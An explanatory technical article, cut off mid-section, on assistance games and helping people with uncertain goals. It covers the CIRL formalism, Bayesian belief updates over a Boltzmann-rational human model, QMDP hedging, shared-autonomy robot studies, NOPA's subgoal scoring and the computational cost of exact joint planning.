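# Assisting people whose goals are uncertain by inferring rewards and predicting actions

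## The problem and its formal model

Assistance under goal uncertainty is the problem of helping someone without knowing what they want. It comes up in robotics, desktop software and chatbots when stating a goal is tedious or hard and a helper could usefully start before the person does so. The approach described here treats the person's goal as a hidden variable, estimates it from what the person does, and looks for the action that helps most given the remaining uncertainty.

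Suppose a helper without a blueprint watches someone lay the first four blocks of a building in a row. They could be the whole front of a small hut or half the front of a long hall. The helper can wait for more evidence, do work that either building needs, or guess. Waiting wastes its labour, and if it guesses wrong, the builder has to spend time removing blocks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) puts an AI assistant in this position in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. After watching a player outline a foundation, the assistant digs it out. When it builds the walls too tall and the player breaks one of the surplus blocks, it breaks the rest.

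### The parts of a decision problem

A *state* describes the current situation, including the positions of the blocks and the two players. An *action* is what a player does in one time step, such as placing a block, breaking one, moving, or doing nothing. A *reward* is a number given after each step to score it. In the Minecraft game, a correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

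Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive, which is called *discounting*. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now.

If the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it, these parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP). If the decision-maker cannot see some part of the state, the problem is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The decision-maker must then use a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each value the hidden part might have. The helper cannot see the blueprint, so its belief might be 70% hut and 30% hall.

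### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave the standard definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and the game often goes by that name, or CIRL for short. It has two players, a human $H$ and an assistant $R$ (for "robot"), and these ingredients:

- a set of states $S$, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for each player, $A^H$ and $A^R$, which need not be alike;
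- a transition distribution $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the present one and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, or reward parameters, $\theta$;
- one reward function for both players, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
- a prior $P_0(s, \theta)$ over starting states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

The game begins with a starting state and a goal $\theta$ drawn from the prior. Only the human sees $\theta$, which stays fixed throughout. At every step, both players observe the state and act, receive the same reward, and see each other's action, and then the game moves to the next state. In the 2016 definition the players act simultaneously, whereas *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) lets the human move first, so that the assistant can respond within the same step.

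The goal $\theta$ can be anything that determines which outcomes earn reward. In Minecraft, it is a complete grid of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding assistant, it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. In a toy example from the CIRL paper, it is a single number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples.

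The two players want the pair of policies $(\pi_H, \pi_R)$ with the highest *joint expected return*:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$, given by the function $R$ under the true goal $\theta$, and $T$ is the number of steps, though the same letter also denotes the transition distribution. The expectation averages over the players' random choices, chance in the environment, and goals, so the score of an assistant that helps with huts but gets in the way with halls depends on how often each is the goal. Because the players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include teaching or learning.

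A single round shows what makes the game hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game. In each round, the human sees the goal $\theta$ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward. For one round, the human's policy is a table from goals to actions, and the assistant's is a table from human actions to responses. The human's action earns reward directly and is also the assistant's only clue to the goal, but the action that earns the most may well not be the one that best reveals the goal.

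### What each policy can depend on

The human's policy can use the goal: $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. The assistant's can't. What it has instead is the history of play so far,

$$h_t = (s_1, a_1^H, a_1^R, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}^H, a_{t-1}^R, s_t),$$

and its policy is $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$. The present state alone would not do. Think of the walls that were too tall. After the player breaks the surplus block, the spot is empty, exactly as it would have been if nobody had ever built there. An assistant that looked only at the state might put the block straight back. The history contains the removal, and the removal is the evidence about how high the wall should be.

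Writing the human's policy as a function of $s$ and $\theta$ alone is a simplification. Laidlaw and colleagues adopt it, citing the CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But in that paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state a weaker result, that in some optimal pair of policies, the assistant's depends only on the state and *the assistant's belief*, and the human's depends only on these and the goal. Lazarski and Fisac accordingly include the belief $b$ in the human's policy, writing it as $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$. The belief matters for a builder who chooses blocks partly to inform the helper, because what is worth telling depends on what the helper already thinks.

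### Where the model came from

Two lines of work led to this game, and they differ mainly in how they model the human. The older one is due to Alan Fern, Prasad Tadepalli and their collaborators. A 2007 conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the user's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the name *hidden-goal MDP*, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gave the full treatment. Their examples were modest, such as a cook who might be making any of several dishes, or a computer user clicking through directories towards a folder that the software has to guess. A hidden-goal MDP specifies the user's policy, just as it specifies the transition probabilities. That policy need not be good, but it is fixed, so only the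 assistant has decisions to make.

The CIRL paper started from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers the reward function someone is maximising from observations of their behaviour. According to the retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, one naive plan at the time for aligning AI with human values was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, recover a reward function, and train an AI to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and then act on it. One is that a robot that watches someone every morning and learns that they want coffee might end up wanting coffee itself, when it should want *the person* to have coffee. This is easy to fix, and CIRL does so by making the human's reward the assistant's payoff from the outset.

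The other, deeper flaw is that IRL treats the robot as a passive observer and assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and points out where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil asks what an unfamiliar button does and tries making coffee. None of this fits the assumption of an expert performing alone. In CIRL it can all be part of an optimal solution, because the human gains when the assistant learns. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows that ordinary IRL is the assistant's best response to a human who acts as though alone, but that these two policies are generally not the best pair.

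Assistance games are now usually compared with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. They start with a language model that can already imitate good answers and collect human judgements of its outputs, typically a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses. They then train the model to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a reward model fitted to their judgements scores highly. In RLHF the human gives feedback from outside the task, whereas in an assistance game the human acts inside it. Laidlaw and colleagues base much of their case against RLHF on this difference.

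### Fixing the human: the assistance POMDP

Two-player games with private information are difficult to solve, so most practical work removes one of the players by fixing a *human model*, a rule $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ for how the human behaves under each goal. It then looks for the assistant's *best response*, the policy $\pi_R$ with the highest $J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding this best response is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, and call this POMDP an *assistance POMDP*.

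1. Make the goal part of the state. The new state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, of which the assistant sees $s$ and not $\theta$.

2. Make the human part of the environment. From the assistant's side, the human's action is now just something that happens, with a known probability for each goal. If the assistant does $a^R$, the chance that the human does $a^H$ and the world moves to $(s', \theta')$ is
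$$P(s', \theta', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta],$$
where the last factor is 1 if the goal is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

3. Average the human out of the reward. What the assistant expects to earn from $a^R$ in state $(s, \theta)$ is $\sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.

4. Treat what the assistant sees, namely the new world state and the human's action, as the POMDP's observation.

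The problem now has one decision-maker, one set of actions and one hidden quantity that never changes. Fern and colleagues picture the result as a stack of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, all with the same states. The assistant starts in one of them without knowing which. If it knew, it would face a standard planning problem.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a kitchen example to show when the conversion works. A human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the human and robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient per step. If the human chooses ingredients based only on the desired recipe and what is already on the counter, the robot can treat the human as part of the environment and has a POMDP. But if the human considers what the robot will infer from the choice of a tomato,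 step 2 fails, because the human's behaviour, and so the robot's "environment", changes whenever the robot's plan does.

In this simplification, the fixed human does not adapt to the assistant. The best response is optimal only against that model of the human, so the guarantee does not apply to real builders who behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have another reduction to a POMDP that keeps both players' choices in the problem, but the computation needed to solve it rises steeply with the number of goals.

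### Updating the belief

An assistant in this POMDP doesn't need to carry the whole history around. The current state and its belief $b_t(\theta)$ are enough for choosing well, since $\theta$ is the only thing it can't see. When the human does $a_t^H$ in state $s_t$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in \Theta} \pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta')\; b_t(\theta')}$$

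The assistant reweights each goal by how likely the human's action was under that goal. The transition probabilities drop out of the formula because, given both actions, the next state doesn't depend on the goal. When the assistant sees only the result of an action, Fern and colleagues sum over all the actions that could have produced that result, weighting each by its probability.

All of this needs a human model. The commonest choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* human, who picks better actions more often but not always:

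$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a^H; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\big)}$$

$Q(s, a^H; \theta)$ is the total discounted reward the human can expect under the goal $\theta$ after taking action $a^H$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. To keep the model of the human fixed, one computes $Q$ as if the human were working alone, as Fern and colleagues do for their initial guess at a user's policy. $\beta$ sets how rational the human is. When $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely. When $\beta$ is large, the human almost always takes a best action, choosing evenly if several tie.

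Back to the four blocks. Say the hut and the hall share a left-hand corner and have the same depth, and differ only in length. The helper starts at 70% hut, 30% hall. The builder now either *extends* the row with a fifth block, which is right for the hall, or *turns* the corner, which is right for the hut. Let the right choice have value 1 and the wrong one −1 (made-up values, to keep the sums easy), and take $\beta = 1$. A hall-builder extends with probability

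$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.881,$$

and a hut-builder extends, by mistake, with probability 0.119. The builder extends. The new belief in the hall is

$$\frac{0.881 \times 0.3}{0.881 \times 0.3 + 0.119 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.264}{0.348} \approx 0.76.$$

One block has taken the hall from 30% to 76%. How far it moves the belief depends heavily on $\beta$, though:

| $\beta$ | P(extend), hall | P(extend), hut | Belief in hall afterwards |
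|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

The builder did the same thing in every row. A helper that assumes the builder is a near-perfect planner is almost certain of the goal after a single block, and that certainty is unjustified if the builder is rather careless. One remedy is to treat $\beta$ as uncertain too. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a method that keeps a joint belief over a person's unknown destination and $\beta$, and updates it from how the person moves. There may also be several sensible ways to reach one goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot has a set of policies for each goal and uses the average probability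 they give to the observed action.

### Inferring, predicting and helping

The assistant has three separate tasks. It must infer the reward by maintaining the belief $b_t(\theta)$. It must also predict the human's next action, because the next state depends on it, and choose an action of its own that helps.

Inference and prediction are linked by the human model. The probability of the next human action is the human model averaged over the belief:

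$$p(a^H \mid h_t) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \pi_H(a^H \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. In the example, the denominator of 0.348 was the helper's forecast, before the builder placed the fifth block, that the builder would extend. Suppose the builder now starts on the back wall and reaches the same choice after four blocks. With the belief at 0.76, the forecast for extending is $0.881 \times 0.76 + 0.119 \times 0.24 \approx 0.70$, about twice the earlier forecast because the helper has learned about the goal.

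The link doesn't run as well in the other direction. An assistant can predict an action perfectly and learn nothing from it, if every goal calls for the same action. Lazarski and Fisac have a clean case: a human is building one of two shapes out of blocks and doesn't mind where it stands or which way it faces. The opening move has to be to put down a block somewhere, and it leaves the robot's belief exactly where it was. Good predictions of behaviour are therefore not proof of a good estimate of the goal. (AssistanceZero, the algorithm from Laidlaw and colleagues' paper, learns the two with separate outputs of one neural network, and nothing in that arrangement forces them to satisfy the equation above.)

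Choosing a helpful action is a separate problem. Suppose the helper believes there is a 76% chance that the building is a hall. Laying the sixth block of the front earns +1 if it is a hall and −1 if it is a hut, or 0.52 on average. Laying the first block of the back wall, which both buildings need, earns a certain +1, so it is the better choice even though it isn't specific to the more likely goal. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar point about Minecraft, where digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the blueprint and adding the final decorations takes a lot. The helper also shouldn't simply do whatever it predicts the builder will do. If the builder is about to lay the sixth block, a helper who tries to lay it too saves at most one action and may get in the way, while the back wall stays unbuilt.

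This comparison counts only the reward from the next block. It leaves out the value of an action that would make the builder's next move more revealing, and the value of waiting until the builder has shown which house is the goal.

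## Acting before the goal is known

When the probability that the goal is the hall is 76%, the simplest option is to wait until it reaches 95%. Many assistive robots use this approach, known as *predict-then-act*. They predict the person's goal and, once one candidate is likely enough, help with it as though it were certain. The alternative is to judge each action by its value under every goal in the belief, so that help can start while the goal is still uncertain.

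Much of the evidence comes from *shared autonomy*, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot adds movements of its own. Joysticks are noisy and often control fewer directions of movement than the arm has, so even picking up a cup is tedious without help. Predict-then-act robots usually blend the two sources of movement:

$$a = \alpha\, a_R + (1-\alpha)\, a_H$$

Here $a_H$ is the movement the person commands with the joystick, $a_R$ is the robot's movement towards the most likely goal, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually rises with the robot's confidence in that goal.

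Robots still commonly act on the most likely goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes silent help towards that goal as the standard method, and proposes movements that show the user the robot's current estimate of the goal. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new candidate goals as the scene changes. The robot reweights the candidates by Bayes' rule and then blends in help for the most likely one. In a study with 12 people, this reduced the time they spent steering. In *CASPER* (2025), a vision-language model infers what the user is trying to do, and the robot then carries out the whole skill. Fu and colleagues point out that this commits the robot to a single hypothesis.

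A robot may become confident of a person's goal only late in the task. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, argue that it may be impossible to pick out one goal on a cluttered table. In the group's later feeding experiment, people guided a robot-held fork to a bite of food. Predict-then-act helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. When the robot instead helped from the start, users said it was most useful early on, when it turned the fork the right way and brought it close to all the bites. This was the slowest part of the job, and the robot could do it without knowing which bite they wanted.

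### Averaging over the goals

To plan over the whole belief, the assistant starts with the value of each action when the goal is known. Let $Q(s, a; \theta)$ be the assistant's expected total discounted reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ under goal $\theta$ and then acts as well as possible, knowing $\theta$. This is the assistant's counterpart of the $Q$ in the Boltzmann formula, and it uses the human model to predict the person's actions. Ordinary planning can compute it one goal at a time.

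An assistant that doesn't know the goal has a harder problem. The best it can achieve from belief $b$ is

$$V^*(s, b) = \max_a \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \Big[\, r(s, a; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s',\, a^H} P(s', a^H \mid s, a, \theta)\; V^*(s', b') \Big]$$

where $r(s, a; \theta)$ is the immediate reward, averaged over what the human might do, and $b'$ is the belief after the assistant has seen the human's action $a^H$. The awkward term is $V^*(s', b')$, the value of carrying on while still uncertain. To compute it, the assistant must work out what it would do under every belief it might come to hold, then under every belief that might follow from those, and so on.

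The QMDP approximation, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, replaces that term with $V(s'; \theta) = \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta)$, the value of carrying on with the goal known. The expression in square brackets is then $Q(s, a; \theta)$ by definition, which leaves

$$a_{\text{QMDP}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q(s, a; \theta).$$

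Under QMDP, the assistant plans separately for each goal, averages each action's values using its belief as weights, and takes the action with the best average. It plans as if it will learn the goal right after its next step, which is why the method is also called *hindsight optimisation*. Knowing the goal can't make a planner worse off, so QMDP values are never too low. They can be much too high, though, and by different amounts for different actions.

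Javdani and colleagues illustrate the rule, which needs no set threshold for when to start helping, with a robot hand and two objects. When the hand is directly between the objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other. If the robot assigns both objects equal probability of being the goal, these movements cancel out, and its help increases steadily as one becomes more probable. When the hand is further back, moving forward brings it closer to both objects, so the robot moves forward even without confidence in either.

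Predict-then-act can go wrong in two ways, by waiting or by committing to one goal. Waiting for confidence wastes time if all the goals require the same next movement, because committing to the most likely goal would do no harm. If they require different movements, waiting may be sensible, and the danger is in committing to one goal without considering what happens if it is wrong.

### The robot studies

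Javdani and colleagues tested the rule on ten people who had worked with robots but had never seen this system. Each person used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup on a table. They grasped each object once with each of two assistance systems, and half of them started with each system. One system was QMDP, and the other blended in help for the most likely goal, with a confidence that rose as the robot's hand approached a grasping position and was zero beyond a fixed distance.

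Both systems used the same predictions. Much like a Boltzmann-rational model, the human model made lower-reward sequences of joystick inputs exponentially less likely. It considered only the user's joystick inputs, not the arm's movement. Otherwise the robot would have drifted towards a goal, treated the drift as evidence for that goal, and become more confident without new information from the user. To compute the QMDP values, the researchers assumed the robot would finish the task without further input from the user. They also penalized the squared difference between the robot's movement and the one the user had commanded.

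QMDP let people finish significantly faster ($p = 0.006$) and with less joystick input ($p = 0.021$) than blending did. It was faster in most trials, and the gain was largest where blending had been slow. The researchers had also predicted that people would prefer QMDP, but the answers leaned toward blending. When people rated on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, blending averaged 4.9 and QMDP 4.1. On a direct comparison, where 1 meant blending and 7 meant QMDP, the average was 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, and ten people is a small sample for detecting one.

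People's comments help to explain why their preferences were split. They recognised that they were quicker with QMDP but felt less in control, and one disliked the sense that the arm had a mind of its own. Those who preferred QMDP had often adapted to it, letting the arm do most of the movement and touching the joystick only to correct it. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot. The human model captures neither response, because it assumes that people steer as though the robot were not helping.

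This study can't show how much of the gap between the blending system and QMDP came from waiting and how much from committing to a goal, because the blending system did both. It gave no help at the start of a trial, while QMDP began moving at once. Participants could see this difference, so they knew immediately when the system had changed. A blending system with a confidence measure that let it help sooner might have closed some of the gap.

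The group later applied the method to feeding and gift-wrapping. In the gift-wrapping task, a person wraps one box while the robot stamps another, so the robot has to predict which box the person will take and avoid it. If the person's hand could be heading for either the green box or the white one, a robot that needs a confident prediction has to wait, but one that plans over the belief can start towards the remaining boxes, which are safe either way. Planning over the belief left people idle for less of the time and led to fewer collisions with the robot than predict-then-act did. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports that the method made both grasping and feeding significantly more efficient, then describes an automatic search for situations in which it performs badly.

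*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that learns how much to help instead of calculating it. The system feeds the whole belief into a neural network that sets the blending weight. Training the belief and the weight together lets errors in control also correct the inference. When the goal was very uncertain, this method beat systems that infer first and assist afterwards by 23% in completion time. Farhadi and colleagues also argue that a robot should help less as its uncertainty grows. That can't be right in general, because uncertainty makes no difference when every goal calls for the same amount of help, as is roughly the case when bringing a fork close to the plate. They themselves note that using the whole belief gains nothing in such cases.

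### A question that QMDP never asks

An assistant that averages over possible goals will hedge between them, but it has no reason to find out which one the person has. If the goal is about to be revealed anyway, taking extra steps to learn it is a waste.

In an invented example, a robot carrying someone's boxes comes to a fork in a corridor. It assigns probability 0.6 to the destination being down the left branch and 0.4 to the right. Each branch is three steps long. The robot can turn left, turn right, or stop and ask, which carries the same penalty as one step. A correct turn wastes no steps, so the robot only has to compare the steps a wrong turn would waste with the penalty for asking. The example ignores discounting.

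If the robot goes left, it has a 0.4 probability of being in the wrong branch. Under QMDP, it learns this after one step and takes one step back, which wastes two steps. The expected loss from going left is therefore $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. This is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so the robot goes left without asking.

Suppose the person says nothing, perhaps because they are looking at their phone. If the robot has chosen the wrong branch, it walks all three steps to the end before finding out, then walks three steps back. The true expected loss is $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$ steps. Asking would have saved 1.4 steps on average.

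QMDP never prefers asking, whatever the robot believes about the two branches. If the less likely branch has probability $p$, QMDP estimates the expected loss from guessing as $2p$. Since $p$ is at most one half, this never exceeds the loss of 1 from asking. But if the person is silent, the robot should ask whenever $6p > 1$, which means whenever $p$ is above about 17%.

Making the question cheaper doesn't cure the fault either. At a cost of 0.5, QMDP does prefer asking to guessing, but only because asking has become a cheap way of passing the time until the goal is revealed. It would value standing still for 0.5 just as highly. If standing still costs 0.4, the robot stands still, learns nothing, and faces exactly the same choice at the next step. It stays at the fork for good. (So does a predict-then-act robot with a threshold of 0.9, for a different reason.)

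The error can matter even when the robot cannot ask a question. Suppose it could instead take a back passage that leads to either destination and adds one step. QMDP again estimates that the left branch adds 0.8 steps on average, so it chooses that branch over the passage, although the branch actually adds 2.4.

### When the information comes anyway

Everything in this example depends on how soon the person speaks up. Say they notice each wrong step with probability $q$ and call the robot back, and that the fork is the only place where the robot can ask. The expected loss from going left without asking is then

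$$0.4 \times 2 \times \big[\,1 + (1-q) + (1-q)^2\,\big].$$

If the person always notices ($q = 1$), this is 0.8 and QMDP is exactly right. If they notice half the time, it is 1.4 and the robot should have asked. The two options are equally good at $q \approx 0.79$, so skipping the question makes sense only if the person catches at least about four in five wrong steps.

Steering a robot arm is near the favourable end of that range. Javdani and colleagues defend QMDP on the ground that the user's hand is always on the joystick, so the robot keeps receiving information without having to seek it. They add that people would probably find constant questions frustrating. A robot using QMDP will also never push against the user just to see how they react, because QMDP assigns no value to gaining information.

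An earlier experiment, *CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011), shows what happens when the information arrives slowly. It used the same weighted average to control a dog in a video game. The player has to shoot three ghosts in a maze, and the dog can only round them up, so it has to infer which ghost the player is chasing. Twenty graduate students played each of five levels twice, once with the computer's dog and once with a dog controlled by a human expert, without knowing which was which.

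On the first three levels, the computer's dog did nearly as well as the expert's. On the fourth, completion times were longer and more variable. The researchers attributed this to a route on the map along which the player could have been heading for any of three ghosts. The dog started out considering all three equally likely, and for several turns it couldn't infer the target from the player's movements. The human expert worked out the target sooner. The fifth level was larger but less ambiguous, and there the pairs with the computer's dog took only 4.3% longer.

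In other cases, how much the assistant learns depends on its own actions. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, studied robots whose users control only some directions of movement at a time and switch between control modes. If two cups stand side by side at the same height, moving the arm sideways reveals a lot about which one the user wants, but moving it up reveals nothing. Their algorithm puts the robot in the mode where the user's next movement should best separate the candidate goals. QMDP would assign no value to the information gained from this choice. In a pilot study with eight people, the algorithm significantly reduced the number of button presses, and it helped more with limited interfaces and complex tasks. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Shared Autonomy for Teleoperation* project, the robot likewise moves partly to make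 the user's next inputs reveal more about the goal.

A more general remedy is to keep $V^*(s', b')$ in the equation and plan over future beliefs. *POMCoP*, by Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, does this for computer-controlled sidekicks in cooperative games. Its planner accounts for how each action will change the sidekick's belief, so it can choose actions that reveal the player's intentions as well as actions that hedge against being wrong. At the fork, it could find that asking costs 1 and guessing costs 2.4. However, the search is much larger because the planner has to follow the belief forward as well as the state.

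### One sampled goal or many

QMDP avoids that search but still has to plan for every goal. A robot can get by with a single plan if it draws one goal at random from the belief and pursues it, but this is a poor way to help. At the fork, a robot that samples a branch chooses the wrong one with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, compared with 0.4 if it takes the likelier branch.

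A helper that plans for a single goal, whether the most likely one or a sampled one, also ignores how its actions would serve the other possible goals. In the hut-or-hall example, a helper that plans only for the hall has no reason to start on the back wall, because extending the front looks just as good. Starting on the back wall is better only because the building might be a hut.

An assistant can keep most of the benefit of averaging by drawing a moderate number of goals and looking for work that many of them need. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, did this in a simulated home. One agent does a chore, such as setting the table or stocking the fridge, while a helper watches and joins in. There are 661 possible goals across five kinds of chore, and they differ in which objects are needed, how many, and where they should go. At each step, the helper does the following:

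1. It keeps a set of 20 sampled goals. These come from a neural network that looks at how the home was at the start and how it is now, and proposes goals that fit the change.
2. For each sampled goal, a planner predicts what the other agent will do over the next 15 steps.
3. When the other agent does something that isn't in one of these predicted plans, the helper discards that goal and its plan. Once none are left, or the 15 steps are up, it draws 20 more.
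4. It lists the *subgoals* that appear in the remaining plans and goals, such as "the person is holding a plate" or "a plate is on the kitchen table", and scores each one.
5. It takes the first step towards the subgoal with the highest score, and then starts again.

With a weight of 1 on the first two terms, as in the experiments, the score of a subgoal $e$ is

$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max\big(L_M(e) - L_H(e),\, 0\big) - L_H(e) - w\,\Delta(e).$$

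$p(e)$ is the share of the remaining samples in which the subgoal appears, and $L_M(e)$ is the number of steps the other agent would need to reach it, so the first term is the expected saving. The second term is the helper's effort, where $L_H(e)$ is the number of steps the helper would need. The last term, with a constant weight $w$, penalises moving things further from where they started, which gives the helper a reason to put back objects that turn out to be unneeded.

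This produces hedging, as in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose every sample involves plates, with 60% putting them on the kitchen table and the rest on the coffee table. The person would need 20 steps to get the plates, and the helper could bring them over in 8. Leaving out the last term, handing over the plates scores $1 \times 12 - 8 = 4$. Putting them on the kitchen table would take the person 28 steps and the helper 12, so it scores $0.6 \times 16 - 12 = -2.4$. The helper therefore hands the plates to the person, who knows which table to use. Leaving things as they are scores 0, so the helper would stay put and watch if nothing scored higher.

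Puig and colleagues measured *speedup*, the number of steps the agent needs alone divided by the number it needs with help, minus 1. A speedup of 1 means the chore took half as many steps. A helper that was told the goal reached 1.29. Among the helpers that weren't told, NOPA had the highest speedup over 100 test episodes in apartments that hadn't appeared in training. It beat a helper that planned for the network's single most probable goal, and its advantage was larger when the network made worse guesses because it had trained on 300 examples instead of 6,000.

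That comparison slightly favors the planner, because the most-probable-goal helper also lacked step 3 and kept proposals that the agent's actions had already ruled out. A fairer baseline used NOPA's own inference, made a plan for each sampled goal and took the most common first action. NOPA beat this baseline too, which suggests that looking for shared subgoals helps in itself. Two plans may both need a plate but begin with different movements, so choosing the most common first action can miss the subgoal they share.

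The researchers then replaced the simulated agent with ten people, in 40 trials. In each trial, a person either did the chore alone or worked with one of three helpers, without knowing which. NOPA again came first, ahead of the helper that planned for the most probable goal and one that picked a goal at random at the start and kept to it. NOPA's speedup with people didn't differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated agent ($p = 0.40$), but with only ten episodes, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

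*MindZero* (2026) infers goals by a different method from NOPA's but still uses NOPA's planner to choose helpful actions. The planner's score has no term for what the helper would learn from an action, so NOPA has the same limitation as QMDP. It can bring the plates while it is unsure about the table, and it can wait and watch, but it assigns no value to asking which table the person wants.

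## The cost of exact planning as goals multiply

So far, the assistant has planned using a fixed model of the person. In the full assistance game, the person adapts too. The builder's best choice of block depends on how the helper will respond, and the helper's best response depends on what the builder means by that choice, so neither can finish planning before the other.

Computer scientists call the general form of this problem a decentralised POMDP, in which several decision-makers share one reward and each has private information. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that with two or more decision-makers and a limited number of steps, the problem is NEXP-complete. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every case in *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Unlike many hardness results, this one doesn't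 depend on an unproved conjecture.

An assistance game is easier, because the only private information is the goal, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a one-agent POMDP by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a *decision rule* $\delta$, which lists an action for every possible goal. The human takes the action listed for the true goal, and the coordinator sees that action and updates its belief about the goal. The coordinator's best policy gives the best pair of policies for the two players.

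Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classifies the coordinator construction as an exact reduction, meaning that it preserves the value of every pair of policies, and notes that such reductions have a drawback. Here the drawback is the large number of options at each step.

### Counting the decision rules

The coordinator doesn't know the human's goal, so it must choose a rule that gives an action for each possible goal, rather than a single action. It also needs the whole rule to interpret what the human does. In the kitchen game of Malik and colleagues, one possible rule is to prepare bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. If the human follows this rule and prepares a tomato, the coordinator can infer that the recipe is soup. If the rule is to prepare bread for either recipe, the human's action reveals nothing about the goal.

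With $|A^H|$ human actions and $|\Theta|$ goals, there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules. The coordinator pairs each with one of the assistant's actions, so at every step it has

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

options. If each player has 4 actions and there are 10 goals, this is $4^{10} \times 4 = 4{,}194{,}304$. With a fixed human model there would be 4. An eleventh goal would multiply the larger number by four and leave the smaller one alone.

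The gap widens as the planner looks further ahead. A two-step plan needs five choices: one now and one for each of the four human actions that might follow. With a fixed human, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ such plans, while the coordinator has $4{,}194{,}304^5$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{33}$.

### Working out the human's reply inside the plan

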